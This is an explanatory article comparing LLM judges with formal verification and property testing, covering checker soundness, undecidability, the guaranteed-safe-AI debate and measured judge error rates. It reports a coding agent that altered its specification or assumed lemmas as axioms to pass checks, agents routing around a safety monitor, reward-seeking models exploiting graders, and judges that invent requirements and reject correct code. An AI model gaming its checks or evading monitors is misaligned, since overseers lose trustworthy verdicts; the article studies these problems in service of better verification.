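# Formal verification and property testing as alternatives to language-model judges

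## What is the difference between judging a claim and checking it?

Formal verification means proving that software or a mathematical result meets precisely stated requirements, with a computer program checking the proof. Property testing is a lighter method in which a program generates many inputs, runs the software on each, and looks for one that breaks a general rule. Both are much older than large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have drawn new interest because LLMs now produce answers, code and proofs faster than people can read them, so people need another way to tell which are correct.

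A common way to evaluate a language model's output is to use an LLM judge, another language model that grades or approves the output by reading it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM judge by its inputs and outputs. The judge receives the item to grade, criteria such as correctness or readability, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, often with an explanation. A mechanical checker is a program with fixed rules and no language model inside, and it returns pass, fail or unknown. It cannot work from a word like "correctness", so someone must first supply a specification, which states precisely what the output must satisfy in a language a program can process.

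### One claim, five treatments

Suppose a person asks a model for a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list of integers. The model replies with this Python code and an assurance that it is correct:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function correctly returns 7 for [3, 7, 2]. But for [-5, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the list, because the running best starts at zero instead of at the first element.

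A specification of "largest element" puts two conditions on the result r for a non-empty list xs: r is in xs, and x ≤ r for every x in xs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conditions as its running example of verified code. Only one value can satisfy both: if r₁ and r₂ both do, then r₁ is in the list, so r₁ ≤ r₂, and likewise r₂ ≤ r₁, so they are equal. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) requires this kind of proof in a programming language where people write only specifications and an LLM writes the code. A function compiles only once the LLM has also proved that the specification allows exactly one output for each valid input.

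An LLM judge would read the request and the code, then return a verdict with reasons. It may well spot the zero, a mistake familiar from programming courses. If it misses the mistake, its approval will look much like any other.

Unit tests run the function on a few inputs someone chose and compare each result with the answer that person expects. The lists [3, 7, 2], [4] and [1, 1, 9] all pass, so the tests miss the bug until someone adds a list with only negative numbers.

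A property test doesn't require anyone to think of that list. A program generates perhaps a thousand random lists, runs the function on each, and checks the two conditions instead of comparing the output with a stored answer. If the generator produces short lists with negative entries, it will soon produce something like [-4], which gives the tester a counterexample, a concrete input that shows the general claim is false.

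A solver-based tool checks every possible list at once. It translates the code and the conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over things such as numbers and arrays can all be true together. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) contains a correct version of the function for Verus, a tool of this type for Rust. Its loop has two annotations: the current best is at least as large as every element visited so far, and it is one of those elements. The faulty version violates the second annotation from the start.

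In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone states a theorem that the function meets both conditions for every non-empty list, and writes a proof. The kernel, the proof assistant's small core program, then checks the proof step by step. For the faulty function the theorem is false, so no honest proof will pass. Correct functions can also be hard to verify. Li and colleagues compare two correct versions and find the shorter one, which carries a running maximum along the list, substantially harder to verify. The direct proof doesn't work until someone thinks of a more general lemma about an arbitrary starting value.

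Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026) point out in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* that a test executes the program, while a proof only analyses its text. A test therefore exercises the compiler and the machine along with the code, but only on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers all inputs but assumes that the compiler and the machine work correctly.

### From the claim to the verdict

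Going from the claim "this returns the largest element" to a passing result from a mechanical checker takes several steps, and a language model can take part in most of them.

| Step | In the example | Where a language model may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Returns the largest element of a non-empty list" | The model that writes the code often writes the claim too |
| Specification | The two conditions, for non-empty lists | A model may translate the claim into them |
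| Output | The function and, where the checker needs one, a proof | A model may write both |
| Checker | Test runner, solver-based tool or kernel | No model runs inside, though one may have written the program |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or unknown | A model may summarise or act on the result |

Translating a claim into a specification is called formalisation, and a formalisation is faithful if it means the same as the claim. No checker examines that step. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace the same process for collections of mathematics problems in Lean, from the informal problem to the reported score, and note that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the specification is too weak, the verdict about it can be correct even when the answer to the original question is wrong.

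An LLM judge reaches a verdict directly from the claim and the output, without a formal specification. This saves the work of writing one, but it also means there is no fixed text that another person could use to repeat the check.

A model can write the output without compromising the verdict as long as it cannot change the earlier steps. Ensuring this takes some engineering. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small logic solver in the proof assistant Rocq with a coding agent. The agent would alter the specification, or assume a lemma as an axiom instead of proving it. Djinnlang prevents the first problem by using an ordinary translator to turn the human's specification into a list of proof obligations. The LLM can fill in the code and proofs for these obligations but cannot change the definitions. The user must still rely on the trusted base, which is everything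 that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. Henniger and colleagues concede that a bug in the verifier would leave the user relying on an unsupervised model.

A language model can also write the checker. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, collected 4,707 false mathematical conjectures and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a small Python program for each one. Each program tests whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the conjecture's assumptions but violates its conclusion. The programs count as mechanical checkers because no model runs during the check, but their rules contain any mistakes Gemini made, so the team audited the programs.

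### False acceptance, false rejection, soundness and completeness

For the audit, one of the researchers judged 177 proposed counterexamples independently of the checker. The counts fall into four cells:

| | Valid counterexample | Invalid counterexample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Checker rejected | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, here 2 of 76, or 2.6%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that fail, here 2 of 101, or 2.0%. Zouak and colleagues give their false-acceptance rate as 2.0% because they divide the two false acceptances by the 101 outputs that passed. The choice of denominator hardly matters in this sample, but it matters a great deal when most outputs are wrong. For example, if 900 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a checker passes every correct output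 and 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 100 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of what it accepts is wrong.

A checker is sound if it never passes a false claim, given its stated assumptions, and complete if it passes every true claim of the kind it handles. In the table, a sound checker would have a zero in the top middle cell, and a complete one would have a zero in the bottom left. Both properties are guarantees about every possible input, so finding a zero in an audit would not establish either. LLM judges are usually evaluated by measured accuracy, which doesn't provide such guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a good average can hide systematic failures, which whoever produces the outputs could exploit. It calls instead for a limit on the chance of passing a false claim, and this limit must hold whatever strategy the producer uses.

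Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer notes that an analyser that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. Rice's theorem rules out having both in general for any sufficiently interesting question about programs. Designers therefore have to choose, and Meyer thinks they should normally protect soundness, though he warns that users abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

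The five methods applied to the largest-element function differ in soundness and completeness. Unit tests and property tests are complete, since a correct function passes them if the expected answers are right, but they are unsound because a faulty function may also pass. Solver-based tools and proof assistants are sound if their trusted base is correct, but they are incomplete because a correct function fails when nobody supplies the right annotation or lemma. An LLM judge guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, however accurate it is on a given set of problems.

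The meaning of "false positive" and "false negative" depends on which result counts as positive. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* counts a report of a bug as positive, so it describes tests as producing false negatives and provers as producing false positives. Someone grading answers would more naturally count a pass as positive, which reverses the labels. Meyer advises dropping the terms in program analysis.

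### The third verdict

To verify the largest-element function, a solver-based tool checks whether any list could break the conditions. If the solver returns "unsat", no such list exists and the claim holds. If it returns "sat", there is a violation, and the solver can supply values for it. It can also return "unknown". According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, in the documentation for the solver cvc5, this happens when the solver's procedure is incomplete for that class of problem or when it exceeds a limit on time or other resources. Statements of the form "for every x", such as the condition that no element exceeds r, are a typical cause.

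When a verifier returns "unknown", counting the result as a failure keeps the check sound but rejects some correct outputs. Counting it as a pass avoids those rejections, but the check is no longer sound because it may accept incorrect outputs.

LLM judges seldom have an equivalent of a solver's "unknown". *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) allows judges that compare two answers to return only "A", "B" or "tie", and a tie means that the answers are equally good, not that the judge cannot tell. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-label scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" with no midpoint. A designer could easily add "cannot tell", but the judge would choose it by the same kind of estimate as the other labels, whereas a solver's "unknown" records a definite event, such as a procedure stopping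 without an answer or reaching its time limit.

### How judges spread, and why people look for replacements

The use of language models as judges took off in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended questions, where human grading was slow and costly and rule-based grading programs were extremely hard to devise. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% used LLM judges before 2023; in 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. The survey excluded tasks whose results a program can verify, so it shows judges spreading where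 there were few alternatives. But LLM judges are also used in software engineering, where a review by He and colleagues found 42 studies of them up to August 2025. In 27 of those studies, the judges graded generated code, much of which somebody could have run. Judges are attractive there because good test suites take a lot of human effort.

The complaints about judges since then concern cost, repeatability and persuasion, and they are more serious when the verdicts are used in training. A judge needs a model call for every verdict, while Zouak and colleagues' checker needs none and takes a median of 132 milliseconds. But the saving has to cover the cost of writing the specification, and sometimes a proof. Spiwack guesses that the proofs in the Rocq project cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code.

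*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested repeatability by having models grade the same 23 students' notebooks five times. With gpt-4.1, 65% of students received the same score every time. With gpt-5, whose random variation the researchers could not set to zero, 13% did. Even at zero, Ayyagari's four judges changed between 0.13% and about 10% of their verdicts across identical runs. Property tests also use random inputs, but a tester can save the seed and replay the run exactly.

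Judges' susceptibility to persuasion is harder to fix. Cai and colleagues showed 14 judges wrong answers to questions about images. The judges rejected an average of 42% of the answers when they came without an explanation and about 30% when they came with a plausible one, although two judges became stricter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a deterministic check wherever one exists, on the grounds that eloquence cannot change the result of a test. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a demonstration file for the solver-based verifier Dafny, provides a small example. It specifies the same largest-element function, but its opening comment calls the two conditions on the result "preconditions", the term for conditions on the input. Dafny discards comments before checking, so the mistake does not affect the verdict.

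In training, the grader's verdict becomes the reward, so a model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, whether or not it is correct. The grader therefore has to use little enough compute to run constantly and be hard to fool, which is why Zouak and colleagues use their checker as the reward as well as the test. People who build benchmarks also worry that a company may withdraw the exact model they used as a judge. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks on websites, uses fixed programs to score all but two of its 231 goals, and a GPT-5.1 judge for those two, which are subjective.

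## Which claims can a machine settle?

A single example can settle a claim that something exists, as long as a finite check confirms the example. Such an example is called a witness. The numbers 83 and 97 are a witness that 8,051 is composite, because multiplying them gives 8,051. For the claim that a function returns the largest element of every list, one incorrect result is enough to refute it, but no number of correct results can establish it, because there is always another list to try. Establishing a claim about every case requires either checking all the cases, if they are finite in number, or supplying a proof that covers them.

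### Witness claims and universal claims

Logicians call the two forms Σ1 ("sigma-one") and Π1 ("pi-one"). Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, define them with a relation R(a, w) that a program can decide. Given a problem a and a candidate answer w, the program returns yes or no in finitely many steps.

- A Σ1 claim has the form ∃w R(a, w): some w passes the check.
- A Π1 claim has the form ∀w R(a, w): every w passes the check.

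The letters come from an older notation that wrote "there exists" as a sum and "for all" as a product. The sum was a kind of endless "or", and the product an endless "and". Denying a claim of one form gives a claim of the other.

Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken some fixed rule. We can check this by running P on x for s steps. "P is unsafe" then means ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), and one bad run proves it. "P is safe" means ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), which covers every input and every number of steps, so no single run can prove it.

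In mathematics, the kernel of a proof assistant can decide whether p is a proof of the statement σ. The claim "σ has a proof" is therefore Σ1, even when σ itself is a universal claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1, but "Goldbach's conjecture has a proof" is Σ1. Checking one finite proof can therefore settle a claim about infinitely many cases.

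Other claims mix the two forms. "Every request eventually gets an answer" means that for every request there exists a time at which the answer arrives. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no system of finite, checkable evidence can confirm this claim for all the programs that satisfy it, or refute it for all the programs that don't. An answer to one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next, and a request that is still waiting may yet be answered. A deadline simplifies the claim. "Every request gets an answer within 1,000 steps" is Π1, and one late answer refutes it.

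### Turing's theorem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G then loops forever if D returns "halts" and stops if D returns "loops". When G is run on its own text, D is wrong about G whichever answer it returns, so D cannot exist.

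The claim that a program halts is Σ1, meaning that if it is true, it has a finite witness that a program can check. Here the witness is the record of the finished run. If every program that runs forever also had such a witness, one could search for both kinds at the same time and always find one. That search would decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So no system of checkable evidence covers every program that runs forever.

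Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to what programs compute. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide, for all programs, which ones have it. For example, given any machine M, we can write a program that first simulates M, discards the result, and then runs a correct version of the largest-element function. This program computes the largest element if M halts and never returns anything if M doesn't. A tool that could always recognise correct largest-element functions could therefore determine whether M halts.

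Pérez-Acle describes a program, only a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe.

### Why particular programs can still be verified

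Both theorems concern a single procedure that has to be right about every program, so they don't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. Some researchers have argued from the halting problem that nobody could ever show a superintelligent AI to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a similar argument would seem to make all programs unpredictable. But a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable.

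Formal verification can also handle much larger programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. It has a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification for every input.

Such proofs usually rest on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out a violation. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0 and keeps adding 2, and the rule is that the counter must never equal 7. The invariant is that the counter is even. Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so by induction the counter is even after every step. Since 7 is odd, the counter never equals 7, however long the program runs.

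Finding an invariant can be hard, and some true Π1 claims have no proof in a given theory. Engineers can avoid many of the hard cases by choosing designs that are easier to verify. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people should design systems whose safety they can formally verify. Kang and Kim likewise advise building a system and its proof together.

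A gatekeeper can also refuse whatever it cannot verify. eBPF is a mechanism for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

The gatekeeper has to reject some safe programs. For example, a program might search for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify this program, so it never performs the operation and is safe but uncertified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a different argument to show a related limit, that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours of arbitrarily high complexity. It recommends attaching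 a separate proof to each instance. This works for the instances that have proofs, but the program that checks the proofs is itself fixed, so by Pérez-Acle's argument it too leaves out infinitely many safe programs.

Real computers are finite, which removes the impossibility in principle. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker could in theory visit all of them, but 64 bytes of memory already give about 10¹⁵⁴ states. A time limit also makes the question decidable, because one can find out whether a program breaks a rule within T steps by running it for T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict the checker returns well before the limit is wrong. A faster checker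 must sometimes return "unknown" or give a wrong answer.

Such cases seem to be rare unless someone creates them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Most violations came within the first few steps, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But programs written to defeat a particular checker succeeded against every checker that used less than the full time limit. Random sequences of instructions are a poor guide to the code that people or language models write, but the difference between these results suggests that the theorems matter most when whoever supplies the program gains from fooling the checker.

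### What "no proof found" means

A language model can propose proofs, programs or counterexamples for a mechanical checker to test. Kang and Kim prove that no model, however good, can get around undecidability.

Suppose a system tries a limited number of candidates for each problem, returning "yes" as soon as one passes the check and "no" if they all fail. Every "yes" is correct, because a candidate passed. But if the class of problems is undecidable, the system wrongly returns "no" for infinitely many of them. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, adding a table of corrections would give a system that decides the whole class, which is impossible. This holds for any computable way of choosing candidates, whether it is blind enumeration or a model trained on every proof ever written.

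Within a given budget, a better model finds more of the answers that exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such verification had historically taken years of expert effort. Each success produces an answer that the kernel or another checker can confirm, but a failure doesn't show that no answer exists.

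When a proof search fails, the statement may be false, it may have a proof that the search did not reach, or it may be true but unprovable from the axioms in use. The failed attempts can look the same in all three cases. A counterexample or a proof of the negation would show that the statement is false. Showing that it is unprovable from those axioms requires a separate proof, usually in a stronger theory.

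A search that finds nothing is conclusive only if it is known to cover every possibility. Any composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, so a program that tries every number from 2 to 89 and finds no divisor of 8,053 has proved that 8,053 is prime. SMT solvers also use complete search procedures for some classes of formula.

Without such a bound, a long run with no violations can mislead. Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program for up to a million steps without a violation. He also ran a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it had no violations until step 1,001. Kang and Kim observe that a failed search in mathematics wastes only the effort spent on it, but in security it can do much more harm, because people go on using the program as if it had been shown to be safe.

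### Matching claims to tools

The table applies these distinctions to eight kinds of claim.

| Claim | Logical form | Tool that fits | What failure to settle it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computed number: "2¹⁰ = 1,024" | One finite calculation | Exact arithmetic | The calculation ran out of time or memory |
| A factorisation: "8,051 = 83 × 97" | Witness | Multiplication | If nobody has found factors, they may still exist, unless the search was complete |
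| A schedule that meets a list of constraints | Witness, from a finite set | A short program to check a schedule; a solver to find one | A timeout leaves the question open; "unsat" from the solver means no such schedule exists |
| A program property on inputs up to a fixed size | Universal, over a finite set | Exhaustive testing or a solver | The inputs not yet covered may contain a violation |
| The same property on all inputs | Universal | Property tests to refute it; a solver-based verifier or proof assistant to establish it | The property may be false, or it may need a better invariant |
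| A protocol property over time: "two users never hold the same lock" | Universal, over all runs | A model checker, or a proof when there are too many states | A violation may lie in the states not yet explored |
| A theorem | "A proof exists" is a witness claim | A proof assistant | The statement may be true, false or unprovable from the axioms |
| A factual or moral claim: "this policy is fair" | No agreed check | Evidence and human judgement, perhaps with an LLM judge | Nobody has given the checker a precise question |

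A small change of wording can move a claim to a different row. "This program never crashes" covers all inputs. Adding "on files up to one kilobyte" limits the claim to a finite set, though one far too large to test file by file. People who report a verified result therefore need to state its bound.

Factual claims are hard for a program to check, however much computing power it has. A program can look up a country's capital in a database, but this settles only what the database contains. Kang and Kim give the example of a true probability, such as the chance that a patient recovers. No mathematical definition fixes its value, so a program would need data to check an estimate of it, and somebody would have to decide whether the data represent the world correctly.

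### Proofs about models of the world

Engineers nonetheless want guarantees about robots, power grids and other physical systems. To prove anything about such a system they must first describe it mathematically, and the proof then applies to the description. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a proof of safety tells people something about a deployed system:

- The verifier is sound.
- The underlying mathematical theory is consistent.
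- The formal definition of safety means what people intend by it.
- The deployed system can do nothing that the model leaves out.

Pure mathematics depends on versions of the first three, but the last arises only when somebody deploys a system. No derivation inside the formal model can establish it, so somebody has to compare the model with the system.

A formal model can fail to match the real system even when that system is software. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data in agreement using a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description of Raft from the original paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with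 the actual program. Testers can catch some of these errors by running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results, but they have far fewer chances to do this with a power grid or a human body.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The most ambitious plan for using proofs in this way is "guaranteed safe AI", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit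 with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets ranks near the bottom, and this setup is close to an LLM judge. Hand-written formal specifications of limited safety properties rank just above it, and a specification of everything humans might want in every context ranks at the top. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models similarly, from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect up to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law.

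They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification for n steps within the model, then it should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof cannot supply it.

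Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, since humans might be unable to audit the system's model. Their last reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

#### Objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the proposal with what engineers have achieved. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the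 software would leave the other 80%.

Claims about biology are even harder to verify. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

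Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains Hypothesis, a widely used property-testing library, and supports formal verification in general. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. He also thinks the weights of even small language models are far too large for formal tools to verify.

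#### Replies

Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025) accepts that the guarantees concern a model but denies that the model has to be exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature.

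She applies this to Dickson's virus. One could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of a human cell, and check whether any of them can help the virus enter, instead of simulating a body. This check would be cautious enough to reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds, describes a narrower goal for DNA machines. Biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else.

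Ammann says the approach checks the outputs of large AI models before they take effect and does not try to verify the models themselves. She limits its scope to scientifically well-understood areas, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and excludes safe chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

Ammann's reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds, who called the proposal "vaporware" in a comment and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its advocates cite well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Both sides accept proofs about software and well-specified machines, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a model of a complex physical system that is cautious enough to be sound and still precise enough to permit anything useful.

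#### Later work

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme to develop the idea, led first by Dalrymple and then by Ammann. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could run safety-critical systems behind a verifying gatekeeper, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only in that way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped funding specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were on course to acquire the needed abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann set out a revised plan that moves £18 million to tools for modelling and verification and starts with cybersecurity. Ammann also acknowledged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme still aims to cover physical systems, with guarantees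 "relative to a formal model".

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also applies the framework to AI agents that act through software tools. An agent must supply a proof before a requested operation runs. The method needs no model of the agent's reasoning, but it assumes that the formal description covers every relevant change that occurs while the operation runs, including changes from outside.

Blocking bad actions one at a time may not be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in these agents. In one study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The evidence is thin. The review gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main findings, each of which rests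 on only one or two studies.

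## How accurate are language models as judges of answers, code and proofs?

Researchers can measure an LLM judge's errors only when they can check its verdicts against another source, such as an answer key, a simulator or a group of experts. In such tests, judges have accepted between zero and about 90% of incorrect work. Much of this variation depends on the kind of work being judged, whether the judge has a correct solution to compare it with, and how capable the system that produced it is.

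### Final answers

The easiest case is comparing a final answer with an answer key. A rule-based answer checker is a small program that finds the final answer in a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. It may compare them as text, within a numerical tolerance or with computer algebra. An LLM judge can instead read both answers and decide whether they match.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors. One of those studies, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), tested an LLM judge and a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

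Suppose each grader receives 1,000 answers, of which only 200 are correct:

| | LLM judge | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 200 | 168 | 179 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 800 | 269 | 0 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 38% | 100% |

Most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 answers were correct instead, about 91% of the answers the same judge accepted would be correct.

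Gupta and Joshi describe this judge only as "an LLM verifier", and its error rates are not typical of good models with an answer key. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 800 answers to olympiad problems with the key, and checked its verdicts against human grades. It accepted 1 of the 275 wrong answers (0.4%) and rejected 8 of the 525 correct ones (1.5%). If 200 of 1,000 answers were correct, about 98.5% of those Gemini accepted would be correct. The task required little mathematics, since Gemini mainly had to recognise the same answer in a different format.

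Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers that are written differently from the answer key. A program that compares text will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Computer algebra handles that case, but may not recognise "all real numbers except −4" as the set (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on one harder dataset they accepted only 78% of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on general science questions, the share of correct answers accepted falls to between 35% and 58%.

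Small differences in how an answer checker is set up can greatly change which answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all of them mathematically identical to the key. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A program with fixed rules can therefore still be unsound, although an error like this one is easy to reproduce and fix.

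Some designers run the rules first and ask a model only about the answers the rules reject. This removes most false rejections. If the two MATH-500 graders made their errors independently, only about 1.7% of correct answers would fail both. But every wrong answer still reaches the judge, so the combination accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, the same as the judge alone. The arrangement makes sense with a judge like the one in Luong and colleagues' work, but not with the MATH-500 judge.

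Language models are much less accurate judges when they check their own work. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking its own solutions to olympiad-level problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, though it rejected few correct ones. Partial mechanical checks also miss errors. The public tests for a set of programming problems caught 82–91% of faulty programs, and a program that checked some of the constraints in logic puzzles caught 35–56% of wrong solutions. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the tasks differ, but the figures show how much the success of a mechanical check depends on what it covers.

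### Code

Recent studies find that language-model judges seldom accept a faulty program but often reject a correct one. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models the specification of a hardware component and a module written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked them to decide, without running the module, whether it was correct. Each of the benchmark's 114 pairs contains two modules with the same specification, one that passes its tests in simulation and one that fails. The fault is a real mistake by a code-writing model in 97 pairs and was inserted by engineers in the other 17.

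Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Their false-rejection rates varied far more, as this selection shows:

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Some models rejected correct modules because they misapplied Verilog's rules. Others invented requirements that were not in the specification, for instance about timing or coding style.

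A judge that rejects most code will catch most bugs, even without identifying them, so Mahmud examined the judges' reasons for their correct rejections. Two models compared each explanation with the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models marked as false. Overall, the judges named the real defect in 94% of their correct rejections. However, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

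The order in which a judge writes its reply also affects its accuracy. Under the standard prompt, the judge gave its verdict before its reason. In one reply, Gemma 4 called a module correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that the module was faulty. Asking for the reason first, with an instruction to trace the logic step by step, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. The same instruction did not help when the verdict came first.

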